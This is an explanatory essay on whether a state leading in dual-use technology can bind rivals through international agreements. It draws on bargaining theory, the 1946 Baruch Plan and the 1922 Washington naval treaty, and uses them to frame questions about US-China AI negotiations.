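# Whether a leading state can bind rivals through international agreements on dual-use technology

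## What it means for a leading state to bind a rival

A state that is ahead in a technology with military uses can try to use its lead to get an international agreement that limits what other states build. Governments have tried this with battleships, atomic energy, missiles and encryption software, and some people now want to try it with artificial intelligence (AI). A common piece of advice is to get ahead first and negotiate afterwards, on the theory that a state with a large lead can ask for better terms and has more ways to make the other side keep them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American AI company, argues that the prospects for working with China on AI safety are best while the United States has a large advantage, and that quick action might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), a reply in the Chinese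 newspaper Science and Technology Daily, treats the paper as advice to Washington on how to slow China down.

A leading state that seeks an agreement may want limits, or it may want time to pull further ahead. It would say much the same things in public either way, so its rival has to guess which it wants.

### Leaders, rivals and agreements

The leader is the state ahead in a technology, and a rival is a state able to catch up. A client is a country that relies on the leader for its reactors or its defence and could not build its own equivalent. Clients sign many of the agreements that leaders propose, so a client's signature is weak evidence about what a rival would do.

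Dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that this describes nearly all technology, so a limit on military use will usually restrict some civilian use as well.

A leading state binds a rival when it gets the rival to accept a limit and keep to it even when breaking it would benefit the rival in the short run. A promise not to build something the rival never wanted does not meet this standard, and neither does a promise that the rival keeps only until it is strong enough to stop. Leverage is whatever the leader can give, withhold or threaten to make agreement better for the rival than refusal. A rival with good prospects on its own will turn down terms that a weaker state would gladly take, so how the offer compares with refusal matters more than how generous it looks.

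An agreement also differs from denial, which means withholding a technology or an input from a rival without its consent, usually through export controls. Because the rival has agreed to nothing, it has no obligation to comply and is free to smuggle, find substitutes or develop the technology or input itself. Denial can still help a negotiation by making refusal less attractive. But a leader can also want denial for its own sake. Chhabra (2025), in testimony to the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, recommended policies to keep "as large of a lead as possible" over China. A government with this goal will find it hard to offer any part of its lead in exchange for limits.

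A leading state that wants a treaty partly to protect its own position is behaving normally. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control in 1961 as cooperation between potential enemies, a definition that Gan (2026) applies to AI in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that states have sought arms limits for advantage as well as for stability and disarmament, and that the successful agreements served more than one of these purposes. The leader still has to explain why the rival should agree.

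### Four sources of leverage

A leading state can bargain with its lead by offering to stop, slow down or share what it has if the rival accepts limits too. This offer is worth a lot to a rival that expects to fall further behind, but very little to one that expects to catch up next year. If the leader shares knowledge and the deal collapses, it cannot take that knowledge back.

A leading state that controls an input can ration it. The input is a chokepoint if few suppliers control it and users cannot soon replace it. In AI, the obvious candidate is advanced chips. American companies develop the most capable ones, the US government restricts their sale to China, and Anthropic wants the restrictions tightened. The leader can exchange an input for a rival's promise only if it is prepared to supply the input to a rival that keeps the promise, so a permanent embargo cannot secure one. Using a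 chokepoint also gives the rival a reason to build its own supply. Anthropic sees little evidence that China's efforts will challenge American and allied leadership in chips, but it competes with Chinese AI companies and is not a neutral judge.

Access to a market or a network is better suited to enforcement than a single large gift because its benefits arrive continuously. The leader can suspend access when the rival cheats and restore it when the cheating stops. But the leader's own companies lose business during a suspension and will press for it to end. Access is also worth less once other countries offer a decent substitute.

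A leading state can also use threats and security guarantees. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) treats invasion, limited strikes, covert intervention, sanctions and a matching arms build-up as strategically equivalent, because each is a costly step that a state takes to preserve its power against another that is arming or that it expects to arm. A threat to take such a step works only if the rival is assured that complying will avert it, since a rival that expects sanctions either way has no reason to comply. Guarantees, in which the leader promises to defend a state that gives up a weapon, mostly suit allies and clients, because a rival is unlikely to entrust its defence to the state it is competing with.

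Much of this leverage shrinks as the rival catches up, and both sides know that while they are negotiating.

### Promises under shifting power

This shared knowledge can prevent a deal that both sides would prefer to conflict. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) explains why this happens in the case of war. Because war is costly, there should be some way to divide what two states are disputing that both prefer to fighting, and rational governments ought to find it. Fearon identified two main reasons why they may not. States have private information about their strength and resolve, and incentives to misrepresent it. They also face commitment problems, in which one side will later gain by breaking the bargain and cannot credibly promise not to. A commitment problem can arise even when each government understands the other's motives perfectly.

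In Fearon's model of preventive war, a rising state proposes a division in each period and a declining state either accepts it or fights. The rising state's chance of winning a war starts at *p*₁, goes up to *p*₂ in the next period and stays there. Once it is stronger it will demand more, and the declining state will have to give way. The most the rising state can do in advance is to hand over everything in the first period. If even that does not make up for the worse terms to come, the declining state does better to attack at once. This happens when

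δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

where *c* is the declining state's cost of war and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that states put on the next period relative to the present one. Roughly, the coming loss of power has to be large compared with the cost of fighting. Fearon stresses that the declining state need not fear an attack. It fears the peace it would have to accept later.

Fearon uses the outbreak of war in 1914 as an example. German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power, and Russia might have liked to calm them by promising restraint in the Balkans. Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing, because a stronger Russia would have been tempted to push harder whatever it had said. He argues that this problem made Berlin more willing to risk war, but does not claim that it caused the war by itself.

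Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalised the result. Call the state that is growing stronger side 1. Let *M*₁(*t*) and *M*₂(*t*) be the amounts that each side could secure for itself from time *t* onwards by using its power, and let *B* be the whole value to be divided. Bargaining breaks down when

δ*M*₁(*t*+1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)]

The left side measures how far power shifts in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side gets what it could obtain on its own. When the shift is larger than the surplus, side 1 cannot credibly offer enough to stop side 2 from acting while it still can. In Powell's version of preventive war, if the states are patient and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, bargaining breaks down when the rising side's chance of winning is about to increase by more than 25 percentage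 points.

Small steps are therefore much easier to bargain over than large ones, so agreement is harder to reach on technologies in which one success, such as a first working bomb, changes the balance of power all at once.

### An example with two periods

Fearon and Powell wrote about war, and a technology race is slower and less final. But a race also uses up resources that both sides could keep by reaching an agreement, so the same reasoning applies.

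Suppose a leader and a rival divide a prize worth 100 in each of two periods. Racing costs each of them 10 per period. If they race in period one, the leader's head start gives it 80 and the rival 20, before costs. By period two the rival has caught up, so a race splits the prize evenly. Assume for now that the rival catches up with or without a deal, because knowledge spreads.

| Arrangement (leader / rival) | Period one | Period two | Total |
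|---|---|---|---|
| Race in both periods | 70 / 10 | 40 / 40 | 110 / 50 |
| Split frozen at 80/20 | 80 / 20 | 80 / 20 | 160 / 40 |
| Split frozen at 75/25 | 75 / 25 | 75 / 25 | 150 / 50 |
| Split that changes over time | 85 / 15 | 55 / 45 | 140 / 60 |

The leader's natural opening offer is to freeze the split at 80/20. The rival refuses, because it would get 40 in total, less than the 50 it gets by racing. If the leader improves the offer to 75/25, the rival is at first indifferent between accepting and racing. By period two it has caught up, and racing now brings it 40 while complying brings 25, so it breaks the deal. The leader gets a one-period truce rather than a binding agreement, and ends up with 115 (75 plus 40), 5 more than the 110 it gets by racing throughout.

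A schedule that follows the shift in power does better. The rival gets 15 now and 45 later, while the leader gets 85 now and 55 later. In each period, both sides get more than they would by racing. The rival could get 40 by racing in the second period, so the leader has to offer slightly more than that. The treaty looks odd for a state that is supposed to be negotiating from strength, because its terms already allow for the loss of that strength.

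The schedule also depends on the leader keeping its promise. The rival accepts only 15 in period one because the leader has promised it 45 in period two. If the leader secretly extends its lead during the first period, so that a race in period two would go 80/20 again, racing would bring it 70 after costs, against 55 under the deal. Even if the secret work cost it 10, it would come out 5 ahead. The rival would finish with 15 plus 10, or 25, half of what it could have had by racing from the beginning. If it thinks the chance of being cheated is more than two in seven, about 29%, it should refuse the schedule and race.

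The leader's own promise has to be credible. A bigger lead does not make it credible, and may make it less so if the advantages that put the leader ahead also make it easy to pull further ahead unseen. In Fearon's model, a state that expects to grow stronger can have good reason to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, because doing so removes the other side's motive to act first. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory were expected to let others make matching gains, and sometimes did. A technological leader could similarly make its promise more credible by giving up something it could not quickly rebuild.

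The advice to lead first is strongest when the rival has no prospect of catching up. Under that assumption, racing would bring the leader 70 and the rival 10 in each period, so the plain 80/20 freeze would suit both throughout. A durable lead therefore makes a simple bargain possible. But a state with no prospect of catching up is hardly a rival, so this is also the case where a leader least needs the advice.

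At the other extreme, suppose that the leader could win outright in period one and secure 170 over the two periods after costs. The rival could credibly offer at most the whole prize now and, in period two, everything above the 40 it could get by racing. That comes to 160, so the leader would rather win. This is a simple example of Powell's condition. A leader that expects a permanent victory has little reason to negotiate, whatever the rival offers.

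The assumption that the rival catches up regardless is also questionable, since many proposed treaties aim to prevent this. If a 75/25 deal halted the rival's research, the rival would still be weak in period two. It could then get only 10 by racing, so the leader could renegotiate and reduce its share to about that level. The rival would end up with roughly 35 in total and should never have signed. Fearon describes the same problem with strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland to the Soviet Union, largely because the Finns believed that Stalin would use the improved position to press for more. The refusal led to a war that, on Fearon's reading, both sides clearly wanted to avoid. Accepting a limit on the source of its future power is a similar concession for a rival, which will want to know what would protect it afterwards.

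### What inspection gives away

In the example so far, each side can see when the other is openly racing. Most real agreements also have to deal with secret cheating, and fear of it is the usual explanation for why arms control is uncommon. Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete, because a state can prove it is complying by letting inspectors in, and inspections cost almost nothing compared with an arms race. They ask why states so often refuse them.

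They argue that inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. In their model, one state may arm and the other may monitor it, and a deal must meet two requirements. Under the transparency requirement, monitoring must be likely enough to catch secret arming that the attempt is not worthwhile. Under the security requirement, monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information, by attacking or by building up its own arms, than keep the deal. No agreement is possible if the monitoring state needs more openness than the inspected state can safely allow.

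A deal requires more transparency the faster a state could arm and the more the new arms would matter. Satellites and spies can sometimes provide enough without the inspected state's help. Coe and Vaynman call this a closed deal, and the limits on large warships between the world wars are an example. An open deal needs the inspected state's cooperation, such as allowing site visits or handing over data, and the trade-off between transparency and security arises only in open deals.

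In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be available if inspection revealed only whether the rival was complying, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly the inspecting state could respond. With good enough monitoring, a violation would leave the inspecting state no worse off militarily than if there had never been a deal, and until then both sides would save the cost of arming. When no deal is possible, the reason is a further commitment problem: the inspecting state cannot guarantee that it will ignore what else it learns. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both sides can arm.

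In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the inspections needed to prove disarmament could also endanger the regime. The United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but it was also helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him. Inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq obstructed inspections mainly at sites linked to Saddam's security. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

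The recordings are good evidence that the trade-off shaped Iraq's behaviour. Coe and Vaynman also argue that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. That is harder to accept, because the US government was already working to remove Saddam and might have invaded even after a clean inspection report.

The United States and the Soviet Union came to accept inspection under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated their land-based missiles of intermediate range. Satellites could not reliably track the missiles' mobile launchers, so both sides needed inspectors on the ground. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology,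 radar and industrial processes. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans asked for access to a single production plant. They also devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted missiles. Some violations could still have escaped notice, but both governments judged the risk tolerable.

It is hard to say how much of that success was due to better inspection design. Soviet political leaders had also concluded that their military's objections were mostly meant to cover up bureaucratic excess and incompetence, a conclusion that may come more easily to leaders who want an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be seriously open to a deal before they can make progress on how to enforce it. Coe and Vaynman measure the trade-off largely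 by what officials thought of it at the time, so their cases cannot fully separate a change in the danger from a change in the willingness to accept it.

They suggest three things that could ease the trade-off. A third party could inspect and report only whether the state was complying, provided both sides trusted it and neither could infiltrate it. Infiltration was the problem in Iraq. Better sensors could replace some visits. And open societies are easier to watch from outside, so they should find it easier to make agreements with each other. When only one side is open, the burden is uneven. The United States believed its openness put it at a disadvantage against the Soviet Union, and it pressed for inspections that the Soviets resisted.

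The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is an example of a workable compromise. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives, a necessary step in building a bomb. Critics saw this as a loophole, but Coe and Vaynman reply that access to the bases could also have given the United States targeting information for a future attack, so a deal that included it might have been too dangerous for Iran to sign.

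## The Baruch Plan of 1946

When the Second World War ended, the United States was the only country that could make atomic bombs. Within a year it proposed to hand the dangerous parts of atomic energy, and eventually its own bombs, to an international body. The Soviet Union refused, and tested a bomb in August 1949. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the episode for lessons about AI and other new technologies. It describes the episode as a rare case in which influential people in a state with a technological monopoly seriously considered giving it up.

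In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no nation could have a monopoly on atomic weapons. The next month Stalin agreed to create a United Nations commission on the subject. James Byrnes, the US Secretary of State, needed a proposal to take to the commission, so he turned to a committee led by his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency. The best known of them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos.

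### Why inspection was not enough

The consultants unanimously rejected their starting point, the plan most people had in mind, in which states would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, points out that civilian and military atomic work share most of their steps. The same mines, refineries and separation plants can supply a power station or a bomb. If a government were free to run them for power, only its own promise would keep it from making weapons.

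The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments, keep track of where scientists and perhaps students worked, and pry into industrial secrets. Good scientists would not want the job, and inspectors who did no research of their own might fail to recognise a factory that used a new process. Rivalry was the deeper problem, because if each country had its own plants, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would give it a reason to cheat.

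The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, own and run the plants that could produce bomb material, and do all the research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could keep research reactors and radioactive tracers, and could run the safer kinds of power plant under licence. Violations would be much easier to recognise, because any government that enriched uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever its reason. The scheme was practical because uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, so control could start at the mine.

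Safe work was harder to separate from dangerous work than the consultants hoped. They expected to "denature" reactor fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb, which Zaidi and Dafoe say is not technically possible. The Authority would also have no army strong enough to stop a large country from seizing the plants on its territory. The consultants therefore proposed to spread the plants around the world, so that if one country seized those within its borders, others could do the same. This would end the United States' special position and give the Soviet Union plants that it was still struggling to build. The consultants accepted this because they expected the American monopoly to disappear anyway and the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years.

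The Acheson-Lilienthal report did not set a date for the United States to stop making bombs. A covering letter from Acheson's committee stressed that the plan required this eventually, though not necessarily at the start, and left the timing to the government. The consultants reasoned that the timing would affect whether other countries accepted the plan, but not whether it would work once they had. That may be true, but the report left open the question that mattered most to Moscow.

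### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present a plan and allowed him to make policy. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for the earlier report, and that Truman soon regretted choosing him. In his speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), Baruch kept the Authority but changed the terms on punishment and American disarmament.

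Baruch wanted swift punishment for violators, with no veto. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could impose penalties only if all five permanent members agreed, so the Soviet Union could have blocked any penalty against itself. Baruch argued that there would be no time for debate. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant might need 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Other states would have only that long to respond to a breakout, a sudden or secret advance past the agreed limits.

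The demand to remove the veto was probably unnecessary. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, all thought that the veto would mean little if a great power broke the treaty. Wallace noted that the other signatories would then be free to act as they saw fit, even to declare war. It is also unclear whether the United States would have gone to war. John Hancock, a member of Baruch's delegation, wrote after a conversation with Oppenheimer in April that an atomic attack on a country for breaking the rules would badly strain America's "moral fibre". He called this the crux of the issue.

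The Soviet Union also wanted a veto over the daily work of control, which would have been a more serious obstacle. But Baruch had emphasized his opposition to the veto so much in public that he had little room to compromise on any part of it.

Baruch was also stricter than the consultants on disarmament. They had left the date open, but he said that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was operating effectively and penalties were in place.

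### Who gives up what first

Neither document sets a calendar, but between them they give a rough order.

| Step | The United States gives up | The Soviet Union gives up | What each side holds if the process stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks at the United Nations | The theory that other states need to judge the plan | Nothing definite | The United States has its bombs, plants and practical skills. The Soviet Union may have saved up to a year. |
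| The Authority starts work on raw materials | Most of its remaining scientific secrets, and control of its uranium | The location and size of its uranium deposits, then control of them | The United States still has its bombs and plants, and knows where Soviet uranium is. The Soviet Union has more theory but no bomb. |
| The Authority takes over production | Industrial know-how, and its plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford | Any production plants of its own | Both have Authority plants that they could seize. Only the United States has bombs. |
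| The Authority takes over explosives | Its bombs, its weapons laboratory and its knowledge of bomb design | The right to do its own weapons research | Neither has bombs and the plants are in rough balance, but American scientists have experience of building bombs. |

By the end of the second step, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium deposits while the United States still had its bombs and the means to make more. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have walked away at that point having lost little. Wallace complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its technical progress and of its uranium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue.

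Zaidi and Dafoe present the early survey as a feature of Baruch's plan, but Barnard and colleagues had already made raw materials the Authority's first task because it could do little else until it controlled uranium. Baruch did, however, rule out an earlier end to American bomb production, a step that might have offset the imbalance.

The concessions also differed in how easily each side could reverse them. The United States could rebuild destroyed bombs as long as it still had people who knew how, but the Soviet Union could not take back the location of a mine once it had revealed it. American scientific disclosures would be irreversible too, but Acheson's committee estimated that the first of them would save a well-equipped country at most about one year of a five-year effort. As in the two-period bargaining example, the rival would make its concession early and then have to trust the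 leader to deliver later.

American officials wanted this order because they worried about Soviet ground forces. The United States was rapidly demobilising its army. According to a history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's office of scientific information, Washington believed that Soviet troops threatened Europe and refused to give up its atomic deterrent without adequate controls. A deal that treated both countries equally on atomic weapons would have left the Soviet Union with the stronger ground forces.

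Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with disarmament before controls. Under his draft convention, states would promise not to make, keep or use atomic weapons, and would destroy all their stocks within three months. Each country would have six months to legislate its own penalties for violations, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report in the National Library of New Zealand. One UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information, including industrial methods, and another would work on control and sanctions.

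If this process had stopped after three months, the United States would have had plants and scientists but no bombs. The Soviet Union would have revealed nothing and could have continued its programme in secret. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), reported in a cable that Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico had spoken in support of Baruch.

The Soviet position shifted a little that autumn. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, describes the change using cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, warned that the Soviet position was weak because it appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Molotov asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and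 Stalin approved.

On 30 December, ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Since the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, the vote effectively ended it, although talks continued into 1948.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on Holloway and on the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, describe him as fully committed to it, opposed to foreign inspectors and apparently unafraid of an arms race. In his Wilson Center essay, Holloway cautions that the care Stalin and Molotov took over the negotiations does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

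This is the best-supported explanation. But Gromyko also said that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons, so Stalin's determination may have rested partly on his judgment of American intentions. A different offer could in principle have changed that judgment.

The terms gave Stalin good reasons to refuse in any case. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process. A survey would also have identified targets for American bombers, and several American generals argued for using force before the Soviet Union had a bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum requiring Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attacks on its atomic facilities. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off was unusually severe here, because the information that would reassure Washington would also help it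 attack.

The Soviet Union could also expect to lose most votes at the United Nations, where the United States and its allies had a large majority. Skobeltsyn thought that any controlling organisation would probably be American in practice. The Authority would own mines and plants on Soviet soil, so a veto could matter in its daily business even if it was worthless in a war. This helps to explain why Moscow fought for the veto, although better voting rules would not have kept the mines secret.

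Espionage reduced the value of what the United States had to offer. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime bomb project, passed information to Moscow. The Soviet secret police also translated the Smyth Report, an official American primer on the bomb, and printed 30,000 copies. Soviet scientists still had much to learn in 1946, when they were struggling with their first experimental reactor, but a rival already getting some of the leader's knowledge will concede less to get the rest. Historians disagree about how much the discovery of Soviet spying hardened American policy.

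American secrecy also did harm. The government was secretly trying to monopolise the world's high-grade uranium. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime atomic bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked good ore and could not exploit poor ore quickly. Officials who shared that belief saw little need to compromise.

The Americans behind the offer were not equally sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that Lilienthal's group believed in its plan. They describe Baruch's team as committed only to a deal that required no substantial American compromise, and they think that by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost hope and was negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet Union was also negotiating for propaganda. American insincerity can explain why Washington did not improve its terms, but not why Stalin began his nuclear programme, which predated the offer.

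### Whether better terms could have succeeded

Some people wanted to make a more generous offer, and sooner. In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiations. According to another OSTI history, Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, concluded after Hiroshima that the Soviet Union would begin a desperate secret arms race unless the United States offered it full partnership. Chace (1996), in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, suggests that there might have been no Cold War if Acheson had succeeded.

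Better terms than Baruch's are not hard to design. The United States could have stopped making bombs on the day the Authority began its survey, and let inspectors confirm this at its own plants. It could also have accepted the veto on punishment, which mattered little. It would still have had its existing bombs as insurance, and the Soviet Union would have got something immediate in return for information about its uranium. Acheson's committee had left room for such an early stop. Stalin's approval of inspection bodies in November 1946 is some evidence that he would have discussed it.

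Even if the United States had halted production, Stalin would still have had to let foreigners survey his country while the Americans had atomic bombs and he had none. He would also have had to give up a programme that he expected to succeed. Truman might not have agreed to a halt either. When Byrnes took a proposal to Moscow in December 1945 without key passages on proceeding in stages, Truman was upset and Byrnes had to put them back.

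Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had more than enough causes of failure, and that clearer policymaking would probably not have saved it. They think success would have required radically different circumstances, such as Stalin dying in 1945 and leaving more accommodating successors, or the United States and the Soviet Union having less to quarrel about in Europe and Asia. Rough parity in both conventional and atomic forces might also have made an even bargain easier to reach.

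The pessimistic case seems stronger. Stalin's approval of inspection bodies is weak evidence that he would have accepted intrusive control, because the bodies would have worked within the Security Council system, where he had a veto, and because he approved them soon after Skobeltsyn warned about how the Soviet position looked. Still, Zaidi and Dafoe had much less historical work to draw on for the Soviet side than for the American one. The United States also never offered Stalin a deal in which it would make its own concession first, so the evidence doesn't support a confident claim that he would have refused one.

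### What the monopoly bought

The monopoly allowed the United States to write the proposal that other countries discussed, and to win ten votes for it. Most of those votes came from countries that could not build a bomb soon. Britain could, and it tested its first in October 1952. This broke no promise, because the plan had never taken effect, but Britain's vote in 1946 was a poor guide to what it would do without an agreement.

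The monopoly was much less useful against the Soviet Union. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Byrnes came to support international control in late 1945 after realising that the bomb was not helping him in other negotiations with Moscow. To gain more leverage, the United States would have had to threaten to use the bomb, and the American public was tired of war. Even a limited strike would probably have led to a general war, in which the Soviet army could have occupied Europe. Many officials were also confident that the United States could stay ahead, which made both a preventive war and a compromise seem less urgent.

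That confidence was misplaced. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science officials who later sat on Acheson's committee, had advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. An American war plan nevertheless assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima and surprised most American intelligence and military planners. By then, the United States had expanded its stockpile from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949. It responded to the test by developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, which it tested in November 1952.

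## Limits on warships in 1922 and on missiles in 1972

The Soviet Union refused the American offer of 1946, but the United States and its rivals did agree to limit major weapons in 1922 and 1972. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to cap their battleships. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap missile defences and stop adding missile launchers. Battleships and nuclear missiles have little civilian use, so negotiators could limit them without restricting ordinary industry, which is difficult to do with most other technologies.

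### Unfinished ships as leverage

In 1921 Britain had the world's strongest navy, but the United States led in ships under construction and in the money to finish them. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* cites the historian Adam Tooze's finding that American output overtook the British Empire's in 1916. In August of that year Congress passed a "Big Navy Act". The 1916 programme called for 16 capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battle cruisers. By November 1921 the navy had completed one and was building the other 15.

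Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, opened the Washington Conference on 12 November 1921 by offering to scrap all 15 capital ships that the United States was building. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) puts the money already spent on them at more than $330 million and describes some as over 80% complete. The United States would also scrap 15 older battleships, bringing its total to 845,740 tons. In return, Hughes asked Britain to scrap 583,375 tons and Japan to scrap 448,928 tons and drop its plans for another eight ships. The Spectator (1921) counted 66 ships to be scrapped, which would leave Britain with 22 capital ships, the United States with 18 and Japan with 10.

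Hughes argued that the powers should start from existing strength, including partly built ships. This suited the United States, whose shipyards were full. It also made the likely result of a building race easy to see. The American ships under construction would have totaled 618,000 tons, and the seven Japanese ships that Hughes wanted to scrap about 289,000, or 47% as much. Japan could have narrowed the gap by building its other eight ships, but only at great expense. Takahashi Korekiyo, the Japanese prime minister, wanted to spend less on the armed services and more on infrastructure and education.

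The United States might not have finished its shipbuilding programme. Congress was tired of paying for it, and in 1921 it attached a call for naval talks to the navy's spending bill. But Britain and Japan could not count on Congress to stop the programme, and according to The National Interest neither wanted a building race with the United States. Hughes was therefore offering to give up a programme that his country might have abandoned anyway, while his rivals still had reason to fear it.

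### The terms of the naval treaty

The 1922 naval treaty limited the capital-ship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3, and those of France and Italy to 175,000 tons each (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). It left out much of what US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes had proposed for smaller vessels.

| Type of ship | Hughes's proposal, in tons (US / Britain / Japan) | Treaty, in tons (US / Britain / Japan) |
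|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 500,000 / 500,000 / 300,000 | 525,000 / 525,000 / 315,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 80,000 / 80,000 / 48,000 | 135,000 / 135,000 / 81,000 |
| Cruisers and destroyers | 450,000 / 450,000 / 270,000 | No total |
| Submarines | 90,000 / 90,000 / 54,000 | No total |

The capital ship totals applied to the fleets the powers would have after replacing their old ships. No power could start a replacement for ten years, apart from a few listed exceptions, and no new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. One exception arose because Japan refused to scrap the *Mutsu*, a battleship that had just joined its fleet. The final treaty let Japan keep it, the United States finish two more of its own ships, and Britain build two new ones.

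All three navies had to scrap their surplus ships on the same timetable. Each had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make the ships unfit for war by removing the guns, ammunition, range-finders and other equipment, and 18 months to destroy them or convert them for permitted uses. So no navy had to go first and trust the others to follow, whereas the Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to give up its uranium secrets first.

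The treaty had no inspectors. The powers promised to tell each other when they laid down a replacement ship, how large it was and when they completed it. Since a battleship took years to build in a large shipyard, a government had a good chance of noticing an undeclared one. A ship's exact weight was harder to judge from outside, and several Japanese cruisers later exceeded the treaty's weight limit.

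### Why Japan accepted three-fifths

Japanese naval planners wanted 70% of American strength in capital ships, and the Americans offered 60%. The difference mattered because a fleet loses strength as it moves away from its bases, where it gets fuel and repairs, and damaged ships may not survive the journey home. Japan expected to fight near its own ports against a fleet that had crossed the Pacific, so it could hope to win with fewer ships as long as the Americans had no well-equipped base nearby.

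Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and head of the Japanese delegation, used this point to get something in return for the lower ratio. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a 1936 State Department meeting at which an official read from the minutes of the 1921 talks. On 2 December 1921, Kato told Hughes and Arthur Balfour, the head of the British delegation, that he still believed Japan was entitled to 70%, and asked how he could justify 60% to the Japanese public. He said news of American fortifications in the Pacific always caused alarm in Japan, so it would help if the United States agreed not to strengthen its defences and naval bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii. In return, Japan would leave Formosa (now Taiwan) and some other islands unfortified.

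Hughes first suggested a looser arrangement in which either country could fortify its islands after giving notice, and the other could then leave the naval agreement. When Kato pressed for a freeze, Hughes said he would consider it only if Japan accepted the American naval plan and a separate four-power treaty on the Pacific. The freeze became Article 19 of the naval treaty. It covered Guam, the Philippines, Hong Kong, Formosa and several other island groups, but not Hawaii. The parties could repair existing bases but could not enlarge them or build new ones.

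The National Interest concludes that this gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific. The American fleet was larger, but without major bases beyond Hawaii it could not easily use that advantage near Japan. Japan accepted a smaller fleet because the treaty also improved its security in this other way. A proposal that asked China to accept second place in AI would probably have to offer a similar benefit.

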